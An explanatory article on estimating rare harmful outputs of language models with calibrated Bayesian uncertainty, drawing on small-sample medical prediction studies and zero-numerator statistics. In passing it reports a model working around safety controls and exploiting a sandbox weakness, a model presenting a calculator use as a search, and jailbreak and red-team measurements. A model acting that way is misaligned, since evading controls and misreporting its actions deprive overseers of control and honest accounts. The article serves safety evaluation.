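# Reporting rare harmful AI outputs with calibrated uncertainty: what Bayesian prediction from small patient samples suggests

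## What is being estimated when harmful outputs are rare?

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model for harmful behaviour before releasing it. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, and a grader (a person or another model) labels each output as harmful or not. The developer then includes the counts in a safety report, usually with a claim about how the model will behave after release.

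Tests use far fewer prompts than deployed models receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of prompts and the traffic of deployed models at billions of prompts a day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported more than a billion active users at the end of July 2026, according to CTV News. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 prompts will find no harmful outputs about 90% of the time, yet the same model can be expected to produce about 100 of them in a million uses.

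Even large tests are likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations but does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of a million, yet it would happen about a hundred times a day if the model handled a billion conversations daily.

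So the developer has to infer the risk from a sample much smaller than the deployment. Before doing any statistics, it has to choose which number to estimate, and safety reports contain at least four candidates.

### Four different numbers

These quantities can differ widely. In an invented example, one use in 10,000 is a request for help with a certain crime, and the model refuses such requests 99 times out of 100. The developer hires a red team, people who search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. The team tries each of its requests 100 times and counts a request as a success if any of the 100 outputs is harmful.

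The red team will report success on about 63% of its requests, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Someone who sends one of those requests once has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. Among all uses of the same model, one in a million ends in harm, so the developer should expect 50 incidents over 50 million uses.

The 63% is an attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that succeed, and it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported 89% for its own jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) and 31% for a rival one. The study picked the most promising of 392 outputs per request for its own method but judged only one output per request for the rival. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much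 of the gap could come from the difference in the number of outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In their own runs on two Llama 2 models, the single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as they made the sampling more random.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate depends jointly on the model, the way testers elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling plan. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

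The 1% in the invented case is an elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one output sampled from a fixed prompt shows the harmful behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal on the first try may draw harmful instructions on the hundredth. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero. A single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but the probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so estimating it by repeated sampling can rank two prompts by danger even when the first output from each was harmless.

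The one in a million is the harm rate, the probability that one use of the model, drawn from a stated population of uses, gives an output of a defined harmful kind. It is the average of the elicitation probabilities, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it:

harm rate = Σ (share of uses with prompt *x*) × (elicitation probability of *x*)

A red team changes the weights on purpose, which is why its success rate cannot stand in for the harm rate.

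*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's method, compares harm rates predicted before release with the rates in real traffic afterwards. That traffic excluded temporary chats, enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments, and everything that came through the company's programming interface or its coding product. The rates therefore describe only the remaining ChatGPT traffic and may not hold elsewhere. Even within that traffic, the method's largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the step as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

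The last of the four, the 50 incidents, is a count for a deployment of a given size. Its average is the harm rate times the number of uses. When a harm is so severe that one case is a disaster, the probability of at least one case is more useful. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. If the uses have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the aggregate risk equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With a harm rate of one in a million, the aggregate risk passes 95% after about three million uses.

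Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes three kinds of evidence about harmful behavior. It reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls during internal use in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", which could still mean nearly 100 cases in a million completions. It also gives results from tests on harmful requests, and describes one incident in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. All three belong in a safety report, but they have different denominators, or none, so a reader cannot take a forecast for public use directly from any of them.

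### Uncertainty about a rate

The test gives only an estimate of whichever number the developer chooses. Bayesian statistics expresses the uncertainty as a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. The distribution before the new data is the prior. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior.

*Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* (Thall, 2025) gives an example in which a cancer treatment works in 8 of 20 patients. The unknown is the share of all such patients in whom it would work. The example starts from a deliberately weak prior, a beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has a mean of 0.50 and carries as much weight as one patient. Adding the 8 successes and 12 failures to the prior's two parameters gives a beta(8.5, 12.5) posterior. Its mean is 8.5/21, or 0.405, slightly above the observed 0.40 because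 the prior pulls it towards 0.50. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.21 to 0.62, which means that, given the prior and the data, the true response rate lies in that range with probability 0.95.

A confidence interval looks similar, but it needs no prior, and its 95% describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value across repeated studies. For the same 8 in 20, the standard exact method gives 0.19 to 0.64. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. With 8 successes, the two kinds of interval are nearly the same. When the data contain almost no events, the prior has much more influence, and the choice of method matters more.

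### From a rate to a count of incidents

A credible interval for the harm rate describes uncertainty about the rate, not about how many incidents will occur. Suppose a developer knows for certain that the harm rate is 1 in 10,000. The interval would then have zero width, but the number of incidents in 50,000 independent uses would still vary. The average would be 5, with a central 95% range of 1 to 10, and about one such deployment in 150 would by chance have no incidents.

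The distribution of that future count is the predictive distribution, and the range from 1 to 10 is a 95% predictive interval. The future observation here is a number of incidents, while in medicine it might be one patient's test score. In both cases, the predictive distribution includes uncertainty about the underlying rate or model as well as chance variation.

Statisticians call these two ingredients epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough, and more or better data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation that would remain even if one knew the rate exactly. *Predicting cognitive function 3 months after surgery in patients with a glioma* (Boelders, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Researchers do not yet fully understand how surgery affects thinking in people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Even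 if they did, a patient's test score would still vary somewhat from one measurement to another.

In the example with a known rate, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the developer instead estimates the rate from 5 harmful outputs in 50,000 representative uses, using Thall's weak prior, the 95% credible interval for the rate is about 0.4 to 2.2 per 10,000. The predictive interval for the next 50,000 uses then widens from 1–10 harmful outputs to 1–13.

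That change is modest, but it grows with the number of uses. Over a million uses, a developer who knew the rate to be 1 in 10,000 would expect between about 80 and 120 incidents. A developer with the 5-in-50,000 estimate would have to allow for between just under 40 and about 220. The range is wider because chance variation largely averages out over a million uses, but an error in the estimated rate applies to all of them. For a product with a billion users, epistemic uncertainty is therefore the main concern, unless the harm is so rare that only a handful of cases would be expected even at that scale.

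These intervals are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. The share that actually do is called their coverage. Checking calibration requires a series of forecasts and outcomes, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss about one time in twenty. Williams and colleagues use "rate calibration" more loosely, for how close a predicted rate came to the realised one. That closeness is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster's stated uncertainty was wide enough, because a forecast can be far off even when its interval was suitably wide, or close only by luck.

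### How far the medical comparison goes

Clinical researchers have long worked under similar constraints. The trials that Thall discusses enrol 20 to 60 patients, and their size depends more on money, the pace of recruitment and the supply of the treatment than on any statistical formula. Researchers then use the results to decide whether to run a large trial. A developer close to release is in much the same position, because it has to decide whether to release with few harmful outputs to learn from, and good evaluations take time and labour.

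Kaur draws on the same history. Early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators required trials to be large enough for their purpose, with the analysis fixed in advance. Small trials remained useful because researchers worked out how strong a claim a trial of a given size can support. A more recent practice worth borrowing comes from the glioma researchers, who published the whole predictive distribution for an example patient and told clinicians that it was too wide to rely on.

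The comparison is much weaker for the data themselves. A cognitive test scores each patient on a continuous scale, so every completed test gives some information about how patients differ. An AI output is either harmful or not, and when harm is rare, a thousand outputs may include no harmful ones. Thall's trials are closer to the AI case because a patient either responds or does not, but 8 responses in 20 is a far higher rate than that of a rare harm. Methods that work well on either kind of medical data could do badly when no harms have been observed.

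Thall explains a treatment effect by imagining two identical copies of each patient, each given a different treatment. Nobody can do this with patients, but an AI developer can come close by giving the same conversation to an old model and a new one, or by sampling one prompt ten thousand times. A large part of the problem is whether such repetition makes up for the scarcity of harmful outputs. Can a developer that has seen few or no harmful outputs state a predictive distribution for future harm that outsiders can check against later events? And should regulators require the developer to publish the full distribution?

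## How does Bayesian regression predict one patient's outcome from a small sample?

A surgeon removing a glioma must weigh the benefit of taking out more tumour against the risk of damaging the patient's thinking. Boelders and colleagues tried to predict how well each patient would do on eight cognitive tests three months after the operation. Their study covers every step from choosing priors to advising clinicians, and its sample is about the size of a small AI safety test.

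The data came from routine care at one hospital in Tilburg, the Netherlands, between 2010 and 2019. This was a cohort study, so nobody assigned treatments at random. The study included 317 patients with a valid test session before surgery. Eighty of them did not take part in the three-month session, and the technician judged every test invalid for seven more, which left 230 patients for fitting the models. Half of these had a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, and about a third had an astrocytoma. Only 16%, about 37 people, had an oligodendroglioma.

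The tests measure abilities such as memory for words, reaction time and the speed of matching symbols to digits. The researchers put all scores on one scale, where 0 is these patients' average before surgery and each unit is one standard deviation. They predicted the later scores from the eight earlier ones and many clinical variables, including age, education, tumour volume and location, diagnosis, medication, symptoms, and a combined measure of anxiety and depression.

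### The regression and its priors

For a single test, a linear regression gives patient *i* the score

yᵢ = α + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ + εᵢ,  with εᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The x's are the patient's predictors. Each coefficient β is how much the expected score changes when its predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The error ε is the part of the score that the predictors don't explain, and σ is its typical size. The study fits eight such equations at once and lets the errors correlate across tests, since someone who does unexpectedly badly on one test may well do badly on a related one.

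Ordinary regression picks the one set of coefficients that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Bayesian regression puts a prior on α, σ and every β, then computes their joint posterior.

The researchers fitted nine main models, three versions of each of three basic structures. The first structure was a plain regression. The second added interactions, so that tumour volume, for example, could have a different effect in each of the three diagnoses. The third used partial pooling, which also gives each diagnosis its own coefficients but draws them towards the common average. Each structure had one version with no further terms, one with an interaction between age and tumour volume, and one with an interaction between education and tumour volume. The researchers suspected that younger or better-educated patients might cope better with a large tumour.

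The researchers chose weakly informative priors, which rule out absurd values but otherwise let the data determine the estimates. On this scale, a typical error of 50 would be absurd, while 0.5 and 1 are both plausible. They decided against stronger priors because earlier studies had used different cognitive tests, so their coefficients might not apply, and because the parameters probably depend on one another, which makes it hard to set a sensible prior for each one separately.

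Weak priors alone would not have been enough, because the model had too many coefficients for 230 patients. *Modeling uncertainty in individual predictions of cognitive functioning for untreated glioma patients* (Boelders, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of patients before surgery, already had 192 coefficients to estimate with the same clinical variables, and the later study adds the eight earlier test scores as predictors. With so many coefficients, some will look important by chance. The researchers therefore added a regularized horseshoe prior, which expresses the expectation that most coefficients are close to zero and a few are not.

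The standard form of this prior gives each coefficient its own scale:

βⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λ̃ⱼ²),  with λ̃ⱼ² = c²λⱼ² / (c² + τ²λⱼ²)

All the coefficients share the global scale τ, which is usually small and so pulls them towards zero. Each coefficient βⱼ also has its own local scale λⱼ, which can counteract this pull if it is large. The prior on λⱼ is a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a very long tail. Half of all values drawn from it are below 1, but about one in a hundred is above 60. The constant c is the "regularized" part. It caps the prior standard deviation of βⱼ at c, however large λⱼ gets, which stops the coefficient from becoming enormous when the data contain little information about it.

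For a rough calculation, suppose that σ is 0.8 and that a predictor is unrelated to the others. With 230 patients, the standard error of its coefficient is 0.8/√230, or about 0.053. The posterior mean is then the ordinary estimate multiplied by s²/(s² + 0.053²), where s is the prior standard deviation of that coefficient. If s is 0.01, an estimate of 0.05 shrinks to 0.002. If s is 0.5, an estimate of 0.60 shrinks only to 0.59. The horseshoe prior allows both strong and weak shrinkage in the same model, and the data determine how much each coefficient shrinks.

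For most tests, the best predictor was the same test before surgery, with a fitted coefficient between 0.35 and 0.74. Only 3.34% of the clinical coefficients were more than 0.05 from zero.

### Checking the priors before using the data

In a prior predictive check, the researcher draws parameter values from the priors alone, simulates patients' scores from them, and checks whether the scores look plausible. If nearly all the simulated patients had the same score, the priors would be too narrow. The check is useful because few people have intuitions about a prior on λⱼ, but anyone who knows the tests can judge a set of scores.

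Boelders and colleagues found that the scores they simulated from their priors covered a "wide but reasonable range". In the 2024 study of untreated patients, the simulated scores reached about −30 and 30, measured in standard deviations of healthy people, while the real scores lay between −7.68 and 2.96. Priors that allow a score 30 standard deviations from normal rule out little, so the check supports the claim that they were weak. It's less clear that the range was reasonable. This does little harm with a few hundred informative scores per test, because the data soon outweigh the prior. Test data with no harmful outputs would not correct a poorly chosen prior in the same way.

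### From the posterior to one patient

Thall's cancer example in the previous section had one unknown, and its posterior was a beta distribution, which has a simple formula. A model with hundreds of unknowns has no such formula, so researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo. In this method, a program moves through the possible parameter values, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and records its position thousands of times. Each record, called a draw, is a complete set of values for α, the β's and σ.

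Two numbers help show whether the program has explored the posterior enough. R-hat compares separate runs and should be close to 1 if they all found the same posterior. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the actual draws, which are correlated with one another. Boelders and colleagues wanted an R-hat below 1.05 and an effective sample size above 1,000. Most values met these targets, but a few R-hats were as high as 1.13 and the lowest effective sample size was 575. These exceptions are probably minor. The team had filled in missing predictors in thirty different ways and pooled the results, and disagreement between the thirty datasets can raise R-hat even when the sampling works well.

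The prediction for a new patient comes from going through the draws one at a time. In an invented case, the first draw's coefficients give the patient an expected score of 0.12, and its σ is 0.54. The program picks a random error from a bell curve with that standard deviation, say −0.70, and records a score of −0.58. The second draw has slightly different coefficients and gives an expected score of 0.05; with an error of 0.31, the recorded score is 0.36. After several thousand draws, the recorded scores form the patient's predictive distribution. In symbols, with S draws,

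p(new score | patient's predictors, data) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ Normal(new score | μₛ, σₛ²)

where μₛ is the expected score under draw *s*. The mean of this distribution serves as the point prediction, and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% predictive interval.

The predictive distribution is wide because the expected score varies between draws, reflecting uncertainty about the parameters, and because each draw adds a random error. The two variances add up, so each one's share can be estimated. For symbol digit coding, a test of matching symbols to digits, the study estimates σ, the standard deviation of the error, at 0.53 and the median standard deviation of the predictive distribution at 0.56. Squaring these gives variances of 0.28 and 0.31, so roughly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the error and about a tenth from uncertainty about the parameters.

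Better variables could reduce the nine-tenths, which is not purely aleatoric because σ combines real chance variation with the effects of factors missing from the model. The researchers name several that probably affect thinking after surgery, including swelling, brain connectivity, surgical complications and later treatments. Adding more patients with the same variables would mainly reduce the remaining tenth.

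Parameter uncertainty makes up a larger share of the total uncertainty when a forecast is about a large group rather than one patient, as it did for the million uses in the previous section. If we forecast the average symbol digit score of 10,000 future patients, the individual errors would nearly cancel out (0.53/√10,000 is about 0.005), and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the parameters.

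### Choosing between the models

To compare models, Boelders and colleagues used the expected log pointwise predictive density, or ELPD. It scores the whole predictive distribution, whereas the more familiar R² scores only the point prediction. For each patient, one takes the distribution from a model fitted to everybody else and looks up its height at the scores the patient actually got. The ELPD estimate is the sum of the logarithms of these heights:

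ELPD ≈ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | data without patient *i*)

Fitting every model 230 times would be slow, so the researchers used a standard shortcut that reweights the draws from a single fit to approximate leaving each patient out.

Suppose three forecasters all predict a score of 0 and the true score is 0.5. The first gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and gets a log density of −0.7. The second is overconfident, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gets −11.1. The third is too cautious, with a standard deviation of 3, and gets −2.0. R² would be the same for all three because their point predictions are identical. ELPD penalises both the second and the third, but because it uses the logarithm of the density, it penalises overconfidence far more heavily.

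The best of the nine models included interactions with diagnosis and an interaction between education and tumour volume. Its ELPD was −1,624.3, which means little by itself. The other two interaction models and the three plain ones came within 11 points, and each gap was smaller than or close to its standard error, so the data do not show which of the six predicts best.

Partial pooling did clearly worse. The best of its three versions was 127.6 points behind the best model, with a standard error of 17.7. That is about 0.55 points for each of the 230 patients, so partial pooling gave the typical patient's actual set of scores a little over half the predictive density that the best model did. In the 2024 study of untreated patients, partial pooling had come first, with a median R² of 7.2% against 5.0% for the plain model. The two studies predicted different things and ranked models by different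 measures, and the reason for the reversal is unclear. With just three diagnoses, though, the data contain little information about how much the coefficients vary between groups, and so about how strongly to pull them together. Whether pooling helps needs to be checked each time, including for AI test results that come from several kinds of prompt.

The clinical variables added almost nothing. A model that used only the earlier test scores and the diagnosis had an ELPD 14.4 points lower than the full model, with a standard error of 10.0. Its median R² was slightly higher, at 34.73% compared with 34.20%.

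The researchers also refitted the best model with three alternative sets of priors to see how much the results depended on that choice. Replacing the weakly informative priors with the software's defaults, while keeping the horseshoe, lowered the model's score by 12.5 points (standard error 9.85), so those priors hardly mattered. The other two versions dropped the horseshoe, and neither converged, meaning separate runs did not settle on a common posterior. Boelders and colleagues conclude that the horseshoe was crucial for convergence. This is fair, but because those versions failed to converge, there is no usable comparison for the prior that mattered most. In the study of untreated patients the same comparison did work, and removing the horseshoe from the best model lowered the median R² from 7.2% to 5.8%.

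### How wide the predictions were

The researchers tested the point predictions by splitting the patients into ten groups and predicting the outcomes in each group from a model fitted to the other nine. The median R² across the eight tests was 34.2%. Values ranged from 13.8% for the Stroop interference ratio (a measure of how much conflicting information slows a person down) to 73.2% for symbol digit coding.

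With an R² of 34%, the predictions are only about a fifth closer to the actual outcomes than if every patient were given the group average. This is because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share of the variance, and √(1 − 0.342) is 0.81.

The predictive distributions show the same pattern on the scale of the tests, with median standard deviations ranging from 0.56 for symbol digit coding to 0.94 for the Stroop ratio. The article's discussion gives 0.72 as the lowest figure, but 0.56 fits the other results better. Symbol digit coding scores had a standard deviation of 1.05 after treatment, so an R² of 73.2% implies a typical error of 1.05 × √0.268, or about 0.54.

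To turn one of these into a range, take a patient whose point prediction is exactly 0, the average before surgery. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 95% predictive interval is the point prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations:

| Test | Predictive standard deviation | 95% interval around a prediction of 0 | Interval from the group's spread alone | Probability of a score below −1 |
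|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol digit coding | 0.56 | −1.10 to 1.10 | −2.06 to 2.06 | 4% |
| Stroop ratio | 0.94 | −1.84 to 1.84 | −1.90 to 1.90 | 14% |

The fourth column gives the interval a clinician could state without knowing anything about the patient. The model cuts that interval almost in half for symbol digit coding. For the Stroop ratio, it cuts the width by only about 3%, although the point prediction of 0 looks just as definite in both cases. The last column shows why a full distribution is more useful than an interval. A clinician worried about a drop of one or two standard deviations can read the probability of either from the same curve.

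An example curve for verbal memory led Boelders and colleagues to warn clinicians against relying on the point prediction. They chose that curve because its uncertainty was typical for the test. They also advise clinicians to tell patients that it is unclear whether the treatment will affect their cognition. In the preprint, *Predicting cognitive function three months after surgery in patients with a glioma* (2024), Boelders, Nicenboim and colleagues write more bluntly that clinicians can tell patients that "we don't know how the treatment will affect their cognitive functioning".

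The researchers would probably have given the same advice without the distributions, since the R² values are discouraging enough. The distributions show what a weak R² means for one person on one test. They were also supposed to show which individual predictions a clinician can trust, but they do this less well because each test has a single σ for all patients. That σ makes up most of the width, so nearly everyone gets an equally wide curve on a given test. On simple reaction time, however, the actual errors varied more among patients who scored poorly, which a model with one σ cannot reflect.

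### What the curves leave out

After fitting the model, the researchers ran posterior predictive checks. These work like the prior predictive checks, but the simulated scores come from the posterior and are compared with the real scores. The simulated scores mostly matched the real ones, but they did not fully reproduce the skew in most tests, and the mismatch was worst for simple reaction time.

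On the reaction-time test, the best score after treatment was 1.09 and the worst was −6.24. The R² of 25.5% implies a typical error of about 0.9. A bell curve of that width around a prediction of 0 puts more than a tenth of its probability above 1.09, which no patient in the sample exceeded. It also makes a score of −6 almost impossible, although a patient scored below that. In the study of untreated patients, the largest errors also occurred when patients did exceptionally badly, and the model tended to predict better scores than they got. A model can therefore describe the middle of a distribution well and still be least reliable in the tail, which contains the outcomes patients fear most.

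Missing patients are a more serious limitation. Patients without a usable follow-up more often had other illnesses, and they had scored lower on four of the eight tests before surgery. By the time of the follow-up, 12 patients had died and 23 were too unwell to attend or complete it, together 11% of the original 317. The predictive distribution for a new patient applies only if the patient returns and can take the tests, which nobody knows before surgery. Boelders and colleagues say their model needs to be paired with one that predicts who will complete the follow-up. Without that second model, the predictive distribution excludes some of the worst outcomes, and more careful priors or sampling would not reveal the omission.

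The model also used the tumour's grade, diagnosis and a genetic marker, which the laboratory determined after the operation. Before the operation, a surgeon has only estimates of these. The model assumes the patient will have surgery, so a clinician cannot use it to compare surgery with another treatment.

The researchers followed a published reporting checklist for Bayesian analyses and released their code, but the main text of the article does not report how many of the 95% intervals contained the patient's real score. The published figures allow a crude check of average width. The typical errors implied by R² are about 0.54 for symbol digit coding and 0.90 for the Stroop ratio, close to the stated widths of 0.56 and 0.94, so the curves for these two tests were about as wide as they should have been on average. Even so, they can still be too narrow for the patients who do badly and too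 wide for the rest. Counting how many intervals contained the real score would be a better test, but outsiders cannot do this because the patient data are private and the released code comes only with dummy data. In the study of untreated patients, Boelders and colleagues had recommended two methods for ensuring that such intervals are reliable on new data, but left them to future work.

### How common the practice is

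Publishing a distribution for each patient is an established practice in clinical neuroscience, but many prediction studies still don't do it, including a recent one by the same group. *Cognitive functioning in untreated glioma patients* (Boelders, Gehring et al., 2023) tested thirteen machine-learning methods on 340 patients and 18 outcomes, and judged them by the accuracy of their point predictions. It reported uncertainty as how much that accuracy varied across different divisions of the patients into training and test sets. For 14 of the 18 outcomes, the best method's advantage over a trivial baseline was smaller than this variation, and the researchers called those predictions unreliable. A clinician can learn from this that the method is unreliable, but not what range of scores to expect for a particular patient.

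When the group switched to Bayesian regression for the same patients, the median R² rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. Some of that gain is hard to interpret, because the Bayesian model reached 4.5% even with the software's default priors, while an ordinary regression on the same data had an R² of 0.1%. If the default priors are nearly flat, the two should give almost the same point predictions, so the comparison is weak evidence that Bayesian methods predict better. The reason to use them here is the distributions they produce.

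Other groups have published similar distributions for different problems. *Bayesian modelling disentangles language versus executive control disruption in stroke* (2024) reports one model for eight outcomes after a stroke, with R² between 0.11 and 0.49, and uses posterior predictive checks to test fit. *Bayesian Physics-Based Modeling of Tau Propagation in Alzheimer's Disease* projects how tau, a protein linked to the disease, will build up in the brains of 35 people over 30 years. Its interval widths do differ between individuals, which is much closer to the original hope of knowing whose prediction to trust. For seven people, the 95% credible interval never grew wider than 0.2 in any of the three brain regions, while for several others it widened rapidly after a few years because their scans contained too little information.

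Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian hierarchical vector autoregressive models for patient-level predictive modeling*, used daily diaries from 25 students recovering from addiction, about 26 days each, to predict the next day's craving, negative mood and smoking. Each student's coefficients were the sum of a shared part and a personal part, which is a form of partial pooling. To test the model's intervals, they held back the last day of every diary, computed 95% predictive intervals for it from the posterior draws, and counted how many of the real values fell inside. Pooling gave better point predictions and better intervals than fitting a separate model to each student.

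Even this check used only 75 values, three measurements for each of 25 students. If these values were independent, a perfectly calibrated model could show coverage anywhere from about 89% to 99% by chance.

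## What can be concluded when testing finds no harmful output, or only a few?

In medicine, a zero-numerator problem arises when an event is possible but no patient observed so far has had it. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the problem to doctors' attention in 1983 with the article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, concerns a contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction, but the old agent would also cause none in a group of 167 about 78% of the time.

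To see what a clean record rules out, suppose that every trial has the same probability p of harm and that the trials are independent. The probability of no harm in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the new contrast agent, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one.

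Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk of one ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and his colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique on the strength of one such study.

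Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI. If 299 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 1%, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to establish that bound. If a developer tests 1,000 uses of a model and finds no harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.30%. At that rate, a million uses after release would produce about 3,000 incidents, but the test result is also compatible with none.

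### Why the usual interval fails

The interval in most introductory textbooks, called the Wald interval, relies on a normal approximation. If p̂ is the observed rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With no harmful outputs, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, this means the test has proved harm impossible. The formula estimates sampling error from the variation in the data, and a thousand identical labels have no variation. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same problem because resampling a thousand zeros produces only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, points out that an all-zero sample gives zero width to both the bootstrap interval and the Student interval, which is similar to Wald's.

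If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, about 90% of 1,000-output tests will find no harmful output, and in all of those tests the Wald interval misses the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for any fixed sample size, the interval's coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero. It is therefore least reliable for rare harms.

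The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the problem by using the binomial distribution directly. If x of n outputs are harmful, the upper end of the 95% interval is the underlying rate of harmful output at which the chance of seeing x or fewer in n tests is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing x or more is 2.5%. With x = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.37% for 1,000 tests.

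That figure is higher than the 0.30% from the rule of three because the two-sided interval allots half of the 5% error to the lower end, even though a true rate can't be below zero. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which the rule of three approximates, puts the whole 5% at the top and gives 0.299%. A safety report that gives a "95%" limit should therefore state whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided, since the choice changes the number by almost a quarter.

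95% Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Brown and colleagues call them "wastefully conservative" for general use because their actual coverage can be well above 95%, but this conservatism is often acceptable for a safety claim.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to repeated outputs from one fixed prompt, so it bounds an elicitation probability. With its randomness setting at 0.7, the model produced no harmful outputs, and the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At 1.0 it produced four, and the interval jumped as they appeared. Anyone who follows such a bound during a test can expect it to fall slowly, then rise abruptly when a harmful output appears.

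### Adding a prior

A forecast of future incidents needs a probability for each possible rate, so the developer has to add a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The probability of x harmful outputs in n tests is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution:

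Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

Winkler and colleagues explain the prior's parameters as imaginary earlier data, equivalent to having seen a events in a + b trials.

Statisticians who want to assume little often use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), used in Thall's cancer example, has its highest density near 0 and near 100%. It comes from a rule that gives consistent answers whether statisticians express the unknown as a rate or on another scale, such as odds.

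After 0 harmful outputs in 1,000 tests, the uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 1,001) posterior, with a 95% upper bound of 0.30%. The rule of three gives almost the same bound, because using the uniform prior changes the bound only as much as adding one more clean test would. The Jeffreys prior gives a Beta(0.5, 1,000.5) posterior, with a bound of 0.19%.

The lower Jeffreys bound fails too often at some true harm rates. If the true rate is 0.20%, a test of 1,000 will find no harmful output 13.5% of the time, and the bound will then be too low. A 95% confidence bound may fail at most 5% of the time. Brown and colleagues generally favor the Jeffreys interval, but they propose a modified version that uses the Clopper-Pearson value for the upper end when there are no events. A developer that wants only a bound on the rate, with a guarantee that holds for any true rate, should also use the Clopper-Pearson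 value in that case.

Neither prior describes what anyone believes about a modern language model. Both put half their probability on harm rates above 50%, which Winkler and colleagues consider unreasonable in most cases where no events have been observed. They prefer priors based on real information, so an evaluator would need to decide which sources of information to use.

### From 1,000 tests to a million uses

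A program could simulate the million uses as it did the glioma patient's score, this time drawing a harm rate and then a binomial number of incidents. Here there is also an exact formula. For m future uses, the probability of k incidents is

P(k) = C(m, k) × B(a + x + k, b + n − x + m − k) / B(a + x, b + n − x)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k uses out of m, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density add up to 1. This is the beta-binomial distribution. Reliability engineers use it too: *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) predicts with it how many components of a new system will still be working at a given time.

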